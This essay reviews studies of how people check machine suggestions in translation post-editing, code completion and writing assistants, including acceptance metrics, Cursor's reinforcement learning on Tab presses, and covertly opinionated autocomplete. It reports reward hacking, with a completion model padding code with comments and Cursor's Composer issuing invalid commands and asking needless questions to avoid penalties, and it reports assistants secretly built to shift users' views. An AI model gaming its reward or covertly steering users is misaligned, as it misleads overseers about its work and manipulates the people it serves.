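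Language models change drafts even more often than human post-editors do. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) gave six open models the same job as human post-editors in 54 target languages. The drafts were professional human translations, so they should have contained relatively few errors. Among the drafts that passed an automatic quality check, the human post-editors changed 52.2%, while the models changed between 87% and 99%, depending on the model and on whether it was encouraged to reason first.

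Judged by acceptance rates, the models were far stricter reviewers than the people. But in eight of the ten configurations tested, the model's changes worsened the text's automatic quality score. The largest Gemma model improved the score from 3.0 to 2.8, on a scale where zero is best, while one of the Olmo models worsened it to 5.7. The score is somewhat unfair to the models because it compares each text with the human post-editors' version, which was often identical to the draft. Even so, a model that rewrites nearly everything is clearly not separating good sentences from bad ones.

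People were slightly more likely to change a draft that followed the English closely, whereas the models were slightly more likely to change one that was already free and idiomatic. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may edit more selectively.

Unnecessary changes give the next person more to check. Some translators in the *CHORUS* interviews complained that chatbots rewrote too much, and when they verified the output they also had to find out what the machine had changed.

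## Code completion: accepting first and checking later

GitHub Copilot and similar tools brought the interactive translation loop to the code editor. When a programmer pauses, Copilot sends the code around the cursor to a language model and shows the model's continuation in grey. Pressing Tab inserts the grey text, and typing something else dismisses it. In interactive translation terms, the code before the cursor is the prefix and the grey text is the suffix.

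As in the original TransType, suggestions the user ignores disappear, but any text the user accepts with Tab stays in the file unless someone changes it. Unlike translators, programmers can also run their work, which may expose a mistake they missed when reading.

### How acceptance became the standard measure

Companies wanted to know whether code completion tools made programmers more productive, but could not measure productivity directly. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, looked for a substitute measure in Copilot's logs. They matched 2,047 people's usage records with their answers to a survey of 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Only one statement was about code quality.

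Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. Of the measures the researchers tried, the acceptance rate correlated best with users' average score on a survey about how productive they felt. The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounts for about 6% of the variation in that score. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the score. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template to tinker with may help a programmer more than a correct but obvious line.

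GitHub later used the acceptance rate as a sign of progress. Its *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) announced a 6% relative rise in the rate, and GitHub (2024) told customers with custom models to track it to see how much the models were improving.

Ziegler and colleagues warned against relying on acceptance rate alone. A programmer with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of suggestions by accident and be no more productive. A company could also raise the rate by splitting each suggestion in two. Suppose a user accepts 27 out of 100 suggestions. If the tool showed the second half of each suggestion only after the user accepted the first, the user could accept the same code and have 54 acceptances out of 127, or 43%.

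### What programmers do after pressing Tab

A log records when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or dismissed it, but not what the programmer was doing in between. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied this by having 21 people at Microsoft work on short programming tasks with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their sessions and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion.

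Participants accepted 34% of about 1,000 suggestions, with individual rates ranging from 14% to 61%. Checking suggestions took 22% of their time, more than any other activity.

One of the labels meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to do so later. Participants used it 61 times, or about once for every six suggestions they accepted. Some wanted to see the code in its normal colours, which are easier to read than grey text. Others could not judge a line until they saw what came next. For example, when Copilot wrote a statistical program one line at a time, an early line called a function named "cost" that Copilot had not yet written. The length of a suggestion made no significant difference to whether people deferred checking, although the researchers had expected them to do so mainly on long suggestions.

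The probability that participants later edited a suggestion was 0.53 if they had accepted it provisionally and 0.18 if they had checked it first. Some of the edits must have corrected mistakes, but others may have completed unfinished code or changed its style. The tasks contained no planted errors, so the experiment cannot measure what share of errors participants caught.

Counting later checks also increases the measured times. Participants spent an average of 3.25 seconds on a deferred suggestion before accepting it, or 15.21 seconds including the checks they made afterwards. A few long checks pulled that average up, but the median also rose, from 2.0 to 6.5 seconds. Even when participants had checked a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again 19% of the time, which raised the average time from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds.

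Deferred checking therefore misleads an auditor in two opposite ways. Suppose a programmer presses Tab after three seconds and then studies the inserted code for another 12. An auditor who treats every acceptance as proof of prior review will credit the programmer with checking that had not yet happened. An auditor who looks only at the first three seconds will miss most of the checking and may conclude that the programmer barely did any.

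These two mistakes do not cancel out, because some deferred checks may never happen. Participants checked a deferred suggestion immediately afterwards only 53% of the time. They may have checked some of the others later or found problems by running the program. The study probably understates careless acceptance, since none of the 12 labels described accepting code with no plan to check it. Participants were also working on small assigned tasks in front of a researcher, and knew which code was new. In a long working day, it would be easier to forget which lines still needed checking.

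### Waiting for a pause

Programmers also dismiss suggestions without reading them, as the TransType translators did. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested whether better timing would help. Nine experienced developers in a university setting used a completion tool in their normal work for about two months. At first, the tool requested a suggestion after every keystroke. It then waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. In the last phase, it adjusted the delay to each developer's recent behaviour.

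| | No delay | Fixed delay | Adaptive delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions | 5,460 | 1,225 | 1,032 |
| Accepted | 267 | 189 | 192 |
| Acceptance rate | 4.9% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| Blind rejections, as a share of all suggestions | 8.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Blind rejections, as a share of rejections | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.36% |

Al Awad and colleagues counted a rejection as blind if it came within 0.3 seconds. They report that blind rejections fell from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a share of all suggestions and the second is a share of rejections. The table gives both measures for each phase, and both fell more than twentyfold.

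The developers' acceptance rate rose in the later phases because the tool showed them far fewer suggestions, not because they accepted more in total. Each phase lasted at least two weeks, but the phases may have differed in length, so these totals can't show whether developers accepted more code per day.

Blind rejections, as the researchers defined them, explain little of the low initial acceptance rate, which rises only from 4.9% to 5.3% without them. But the 0.3-second limit probably misses many suggestions that nobody read. Someone who presses the next key after half a second has had very little time to assess a line of code, especially if they were already thinking about what to type.

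Every developer went through the phases in the same order, so practice or a change in their work could account for part of the improvement. Also, the nine, out of 25 invited, were volunteers who had kept using the tool. Even so, the rise from 4.9% to 15.4% is large enough that timing probably mattered. The further rise to 18.6% is less certain. The reported p-value of 0.045 assumes the suggestions were independent, but they all went to the same nine people. The adaptive version also never waited less than 0.8 seconds, so it may have done better simply by avoiding the shortest delays.

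The adaptive version recalculated its delay every minute with the formula

D = B × (1 − K·S)

where B is a standard delay, K limits how far the delay can move, and S rises from −1 when the developer has accepted nothing in the last minute to +1 when they have accepted everything. For someone writing new code, B was 1.1 seconds and K about 0.27, so the delay ranged from 1.4 seconds down to 0.8. The tool used longer delays when a second model judged that the developer was debugging, and it changed the delay by at most a tenth of a second at a time.

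Showing suggestions sooner to developers who accept more of them makes sense if people accept suggestions because they are useful. But a developer who had stopped reading and accepted everything would also get suggestions sooner, even though slowing down might be safer.

### Filtering out likely rejections

Instead of changing the timing, a tool can predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion and hide it if the chance is low. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when this saves time. Like the TransType benefit calculation, their formula weighs reading time against typing time. A suggestion is worth showing if the probability of acceptance is greater than

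P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

where V is the time the programmer spends checking the suggestion before deciding, L the time spent waiting for it, W the time needed to write the code by hand after rejecting it, and E the time spent editing it after accepting it.

Suppose the code would take 24 seconds to write, and the programmer spends three seconds checking the suggestion and four editing it, with no waiting. The threshold is 3/20, or 15%. If the programmer also spends 12 seconds checking the code after accepting it, that time counts toward E, and the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%. A tool that counted only the time before acceptance would show many suggestions that took the programmer more time than they saved.

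The researchers could not predict checking times well enough to use the full formula, so they predicted only the probability of acceptance. They tested the filter on two weeks of records from 535 programmers. At one setting, it would have hidden 53% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of those it hid.

Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. The correct figure from their own numbers is about 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 53, including about 4.6 that programmers had accepted. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among the 47 suggestions shown. This is still a sharp rise, but programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

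Tests with real users found a similar trade-off. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) gave some users of JetBrains code editors a filter and compared them with users who had none. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. None of those falls was statistically significant, and each test had fewer than 300 users, but some loss is likely whenever a filter hides useful suggestions.

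### Why optimising acceptance favours short suggestions

A tool can also use predicted acceptance to choose between several suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short ones, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being right, a seven-line function has only a 48% chance of being entirely right. A system that maximises acceptance will therefore offer just the first line, even when the whole function would save more work.

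They tested this with 164 Python problems with correct solutions. For each problem, they cut the solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot records to predict which fragment a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written at least one line, that fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was just the first token, which might be a single word such as "return". When the programmer had written only a description of the function, the predictions did not clearly favour short fragments.

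Every fragment in this test was correct, so the model lost useful code without avoiding any errors. But no programmer saw the fragments, and the model may have learned the preference from Copilot's suggestions, which tend to be short. The experiment shows that the bias is plausible, but not how strong it would be in a finished product.

In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* described the same problem in Copilot. GitHub had originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It had therefore begun to optimise other measures as well, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. One early version then padded its code with comments, an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

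### Training on the Tab key

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, went further and trained its completion model directly on what users accepted and rejected. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the process, which uses reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others. The loop has five steps:

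1. After a keystroke or cursor movement, the model either proposes an edit or shows nothing.
2. If the model proposes an edit, the user accepts it with Tab or rejects it.
3. The company converts the response into a reward. In its simplified example, an acceptance earns 0.75, a rejection costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero.
4. Training adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
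5. Cursor releases the new model to users and collects fresh responses, because the method needs data from the current version. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

If p is the probability that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it expects to do worse than that. The company's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, which may reduce the bias towards short ones.

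The adjustment in the fourth step follows a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of J = average of [ R × gradient of log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the average reward, R the reward for one action, and π(a | s) the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s. A positive reward raises the probability of that action, and a negative one lowers it.

There is a good case for training this way. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, more than any team of paid reviewers could assess, and the people responding to its suggestions are doing their own work. The model can also learn when not to interrupt. Cursor's users influence later versions within hours, whereas TransType2's users repeatedly asked why that system could not learn from their corrections.

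The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub achieved similar results with its next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code. GitHub trained that model with scores from a large reasoning model instead of users' acceptances, then tested each release against the previous one with users.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number of acceptances |
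| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, April 2025 | +18% | +10% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, May 2025 | −19% | +23% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, November 2025 | −25% | +27% | −4% |

The last column combines the other two, assuming users did the same amount of coding with both versions. In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of acceptances hardly changed. This benefited programmers, who got about as much accepted code with fewer interruptions. But the higher rate is not evidence that they had become less strict or that the code contained fewer faults.

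### What the training signal leaves out

A reward for acceptance is the same whether the programmer has read the code before pressing Tab or plans to read it later. Suppose the model can fill a gap in two ways. One version looks natural but fails when a list is empty, and 60% of programmers accept it. The other is correct but looks unusual, and 40% accept it. In Cursor's simplified scheme, the faulty version receives an average reward of 0.35 and the correct one 0.15, so training favours the faulty version.

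Programmers who notice the problem after pressing Tab will fix it, but the fix will not change a reward that depends only on acceptance. Jackson and colleagues do not report any such effect in Cursor's model, but their published results would not show one, since they cover only how many suggestions the model made and how often users accepted them.

If a translator overlooks a wrong word, an adaptive translation system might offer it to that translator again. A code completion model learns from the responses of a very large number of people, so one person's slip has almost no effect. A mistake that most people overlook is more serious, because their acceptances all push the model in the same direction.

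Rejections also distort the signal when the programmer hasn't read the suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that records a rejection unless the user presses Tab within ten seconds, before doing anything else. A good suggestion therefore counts as a bad one if the programmer is on the phone. Such rejections can usefully teach the model when people are busy, but not whether the code was right.

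By March 2026, Cursor had applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released new versions as often as every five hours. In a test with users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking. It had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Composer also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed how it scored both behaviours.

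Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect than simulated tests do, since people trying to get work done will not tolerate a model that only appears to help. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice, but weaker for subtle bugs, because users may be pleased with the code at first and run into trouble weeks later. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and most hidden bugs would not affect a measure like that.

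### Measuring what survives

If people accept first and check later, it makes sense to ask how much of the accepted code remains. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring the share of accepted suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had already collected these figures, counting a suggestion as mostly unchanged if users had altered less than a third of it:

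| Time since acceptance | Completely unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Users altered 36% of the suggestions within half a minute, and only another 18% over the next nine and a half minutes. This fits with users checking code soon after accepting it, although they might also have been adapting a useful template.

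*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on what users changed. Lightspeed suggests instructions for Ansible, a system that automates computer management. Its 3,910 returning users accepted 65.9% of 62,099 suggestions, but later deleted 18% of the accepted ones and rewrote at least half of each suggestion in another 7%.

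The researchers propose a "strong acceptance" rate, which excludes suggestions that users deleted, mostly rewrote or changed in a critical part. That rate was 49.1%. They think some users may have found the grey text hard to read, accepted it to get a better look and then removed it. Others may have been trying out different requests.

Strong acceptance is closer to what users found useful, but it still doesn't distinguish mistakes from matters of taste. The name of an Ansible module, the component that performs a task, counts as a critical part. In a fifth of the cases where users edited this name, they only replaced the full name with a shorter equivalent.

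Worse, measuring oversight by survival can give a careless programmer a better score than a careful one. Suppose two programmers each accept 100 suggestions, ten of which are faulty. One fixes all ten faults within ten minutes, so 90 suggestions survive unchanged. The other never looks at the code again, so all 100 survive. A company that trained a model on survival would reward correct code, but also faults that nobody notices in time.

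Other measures address different weaknesses of the acceptance rate. JetBrains tracks the share of all code that comes from completions, which a company can't raise by splitting suggestions in two. It also counts cancellations, such as pressing Escape, separately from cases where the user keeps typing. A cancellation is deliberate, so it is better evidence that the user noticed the suggestion.

de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, trained a filter that treats any suggestion the user asked for as wanted, even if the user then rejected it. They point out that a rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding a programmer of the right function while getting the details wrong.

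None of these measures shows whether the code works. GitHub runs automated tests on code from its models before release, which catches some faults. But those tests assess the model, and a company would still need to plant errors or get an independent review to find out which faults its programmers catch.

Developers' own sense of their productivity can also be wrong. De Moor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joel Becker and others in which experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The translators in the first TransType trial made the same mistake.

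### Predicting acceptance without judging the code

In the Microsoft experiment, programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions they were checking, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code. Mozannar and colleagues later built a model to predict these decisions, and adding labels for what programmers were doing raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. The acceptance rate therefore partly reflects how often suggestions arrive when someone is ready to consider them.

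Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, if others on the same project had done so, and if more time had passed between suggestions. They also accepted more often when there was less code before the cursor and when they used an older version of the editor.

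The researchers used features like these to predict the developer's decision before the suggestion appeared. Their model was right 97% of the time on the original data, in which one outcome was much more common than the other, and 92% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. The two most important features were the editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate.

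In this company's records, newer editor versions did not have higher acceptance rates. This is surprising, because newer versions tended to come with newer models, which should have made better suggestions. Developers who put off updating may be more willing to accept suggestions, or may do more routine work.

Developers may still read the code they accept even when their acceptances are highly predictable. Someone on a project full of routine code may receive good suggestions, check them all and accept nearly every one. But the features that Jiang and colleagues found to matter did not include whether the code was correct. If a company can predict most acceptances from a developer's history and software version, it learns little about a particular piece of code when that developer accepts it.

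## Writing assistants: suggestions that change what people want to say

Translators can compare a suggestion with the source text, and programmers can run the code. Someone writing an opinion or a personal email can only check whether the suggestion says what they mean, and reading it could change what they mean. If it does, they may sincerely accept something they would not have said on their own.

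Writing assistants in email programs and word processors mostly work like Copilot, so a suggestion disappears if the writer ignores it. In code and translation, this default keeps unread errors out of the finished work. It protects less against a suggestion that the writer reads and dismisses, because the idea can stay in the writer's mind.

### Shorter and more predictable captions

Even single-word suggestions can change what people write. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write specific, accurate captions for 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three predicted words for four of the photographs, showed none for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when the language model was fairly confident.

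The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have ranked it among its top three guesses before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

| Average per caption | No suggestions | Suggestions always on | Only confident suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable words | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
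| All words | 14.6 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

With suggestions always on, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). They may have replaced precise words with suggested ones, such as "hitter" with "man". They may also have skipped words. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested on the keyboard, tap it, and leave out "green".

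People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter, so they weren't simply trying to type as little as possible. But they may still have saved effort in a more limited way, by choosing words that were suggested, since "tennis" takes only one tap as a suggestion and "green" takes five to type.

The suggestions also reduced typing errors. Of the 124 captions that contained a typo, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions. When Arnold and colleagues asked which keyboard best helped people be accurate, specific and fast, the one with constant suggestions got 206 of the 327 votes and the one without suggestions got 20. The writers don't seem to have missed the words they left out. A reviewer would also have had no reason to object to a caption that didn't mention the colour of a tennis court.

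In his doctoral thesis, Arnold (2020) found that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did. Suggesting phrases with a positive slant also led people to write more positively.

### Indian and American writers

A suggestion that is predictable for one group may be foreign to another. In the study *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o.

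The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. None of the Indian participants ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested, but essays by Indians and Americans were still more alike when both groups had suggestions.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of Indian and American essays (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
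| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the program, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The program could barely tell the assisted emails apart. It did little better than always guessing the larger group, which would have been right about 55% of the time. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. Some Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while the assisted essays tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

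Part of this convergence is mechanical, because both groups' essays contained a lot of text from the same model. It is less clear that the suggestions changed what people wanted to write about. Three of the 36 Indian participants who got suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be due to chance.

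Suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's, even though participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw and dismissed 69% of the rest within half a second. The assistant offered something new at almost every pause, so a writer could dismiss many suggestions and still take half the essay from the few they accepted. An auditor who saw only the logged acceptances and dismissals would have wrongly concluded that participants mostly ignored the assistant.

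### Assistants with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions as well as their wording. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about their own views.

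Judges who rated each sentence found that the assistant moved the writing towards the view its suggestions supported by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The effect on the survey answers was smaller, at d = 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one. Among those who used the positive assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

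The assistant changed the answers of roughly ten people in every hundred, but nobody could identify them. Asking the participants would not have helped much, because more than half of those who disagreed with the assistant still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% of them thought it had influenced their argument.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first had 1,485 people write about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided.

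The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded each person's opinion weeks beforehand, so they could measure how far it moved. People with a biased assistant moved towards the assistant's position, and the control group did not.

The effect has therefore appeared with several topics and three generations of model. But four of the five researchers behind the 2023 experiment also worked on the 2026 ones, so the later experiments are not independent replications. The participants were also paid by the task. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, points out that people paid this way have less reason than ordinary writers to make sure a suggestion matches what they mean. That could inflate the effect on the essays, though it explains less of the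 change in the survey answers.

### Effort, persuasion or self-belief

These results have at least three possible explanations. People may accept suggestions to save effort, without believing them. They may find the arguments convincing. Or they may write something partly because it was on the screen and then come to believe it, since people tend to infer their opinions from what they have said.

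Saving effort explains some of what people wrote. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant had the largest effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the effect was still about half as large for those who spent four to six minutes. Saving effort also can't easily explain the survey answers, since ticking "yes" takes no more work than ticking "no".

Persuasion is harder to rule out. Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave one group the assistant's arguments as a list to read before writing, and the list changed opinions less than the suggestions did. If only the information mattered, the two should have changed opinions about equally. However, people may have skimmed the list, whereas the suggestions kept interrupting them. Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence and did not build up as people read more arguments. This is weak evidence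 against persuasion, because one good argument at the start could be enough.

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the people given suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions also shifted. The idea that people come to believe what they have written doesn't easily explain this. Selection probably doesn't either, because people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept fewer of its suggestions, so this group should have leaned away from the assistant's position.

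What these people read may still have changed what they wrote. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant and found that topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after allowing for text that writers had accepted directly. The assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed, so some writers would probably have covered those topics anyway.

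The researchers also showed 19 writers replays of their sessions and asked what they had been thinking. Many had not finished working out their own ideas when the first suggestion appeared. They then spent their time judging the suggestions and developing the ones they agreed with, which Bhat and colleagues call "reactive writing". They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

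The experiments rule out saving effort as the whole explanation, but they don't separate being persuaded by the suggestions from coming to believe what one has written. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed the experiments to identify the mechanism. One way to identify it would be to show two groups the same suggestions at the same pace and have only one group write about the topic. If the readers' opinions changed as much as the writers', writing would not be necessary for the effect.

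### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

These experiments all took place in single sessions on topics the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

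Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because outside an experiment nobody can make people sit through a persuasive conversation.

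The stealth effect is about a sixth as large as the effect on survey answers in the 2023 writing experiment. The writing experiments also assigned the topic, and few people ordinarily write essays about fracking. Biased autocomplete therefore probably affects public opinion much less than it affected participants' opinions in the laboratory.

But a chatbot conversation differs from inline completion in ways that could matter. The chatbot's words appear as a separate message, and the user can argue with them, ask for evidence or change the subject. The dialogues about British policy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lasted a median of 14 minutes, with six turns. An inline suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence, often in the first person, and pressing Tab makes it the writer's statement. Velez and colleagues did not test the influence of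 inline suggestions.

The reassuring result also doesn't carry over well to people who review a machine's work. A chatbot user may rarely mention economic policy, so a biased chatbot has few chances to influence their views on it. But a reviewer sees the machine's answer to every question they have to decide.

### Warnings

In the second 2026 experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before writing or immediately afterwards.

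Warnings can change what people think of an assistant without changing its effect on them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with a chatbot inclined to take their side. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less and consider it less objective. But the label did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

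A more specific warning did work in a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning participants that the model was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. In the transcripts, the warned participants pushed back more and were less receptive. A warning about bias against their own party may motivate people more than a general caution does, and a conversation gives them room to object.

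Still, almost three-quarters of the effect remained. The chatbot in this experiment was correcting mistakes, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. A warning like this could raise a reviewer's catch rate simply by making them reject more suggestions overall, including good ones.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

If seeing a suggestion distorts a person's judgement, an obvious solution is to ask for that judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

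Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group got no advice. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient to replace.

| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Designs that force thought |
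| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the advice was wrong, people who were shown it right away chose the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no advice on the same meals. With the forcing designs, people caught the wrong advice 52% of the time instead of 36%, and the share of correct answers more than tripled. But they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no advice.

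The forcing designs also did not improve results overall. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, we can infer from the figures that when the advice was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately, and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. Resisting good advice roughly cancelled out the gain from resisting bad advice. The forcing designs would be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

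The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting for the advice or having to ask for it. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who said they enjoyed hard thinking improved significantly when the advice was wrong.

On average, people rated the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 out of five compared with 2.64) but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78). But across the experiment, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. Some of the pattern may instead arise because catching an AI's mistakes gives people good reason to trust it less.

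The extra time needed to answer first depends on the task. Choosing an ingredient takes a few seconds, but a writer has to produce a draft. In the Indian–American experiment, Indians took 278 seconds per text without suggestions and 180 with them, and Americans took 232 and 161. Writing unaided first would have taken at least 55% longer for the Indians and 44% longer for the Americans than writing with suggestions, even before they looked at any. Noting the main points in advance would be quicker, and might protect the argument if not the wording.

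### When the first answer drifts too

Answering before seeing a suggestion protects a judgement from that suggestion, but earlier suggestions may already have influenced it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces, said whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall, and then saw the answer from an AI system with a known bias. They changed their answers in 33% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs.

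Participants' answers were slightly biased at first, but this bias disappeared with practice before they met the AI. Interacting with the biased system for 300 rounds then made them more biased. Similarly, a reviewer who gives an answer before seeing the machine's on every case may start to anticipate the machine's answer after a few hundred cases.

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues also suggests that stating an opinion beforehand is not enough to keep it from changing. All the participants had stated their opinions weeks before they used the assistant, and those opinions still moved. They may not have remembered their earlier answers, and nothing reminded them while they wrote. But the earlier answers did let the researchers detect the change.

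### What agreement is worth

Agreement between a person and a machine is good evidence that an answer is right only if the person could have disagreed for reasons of their own. Suppose a machine and a person working alone answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of the questions, and only 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong.

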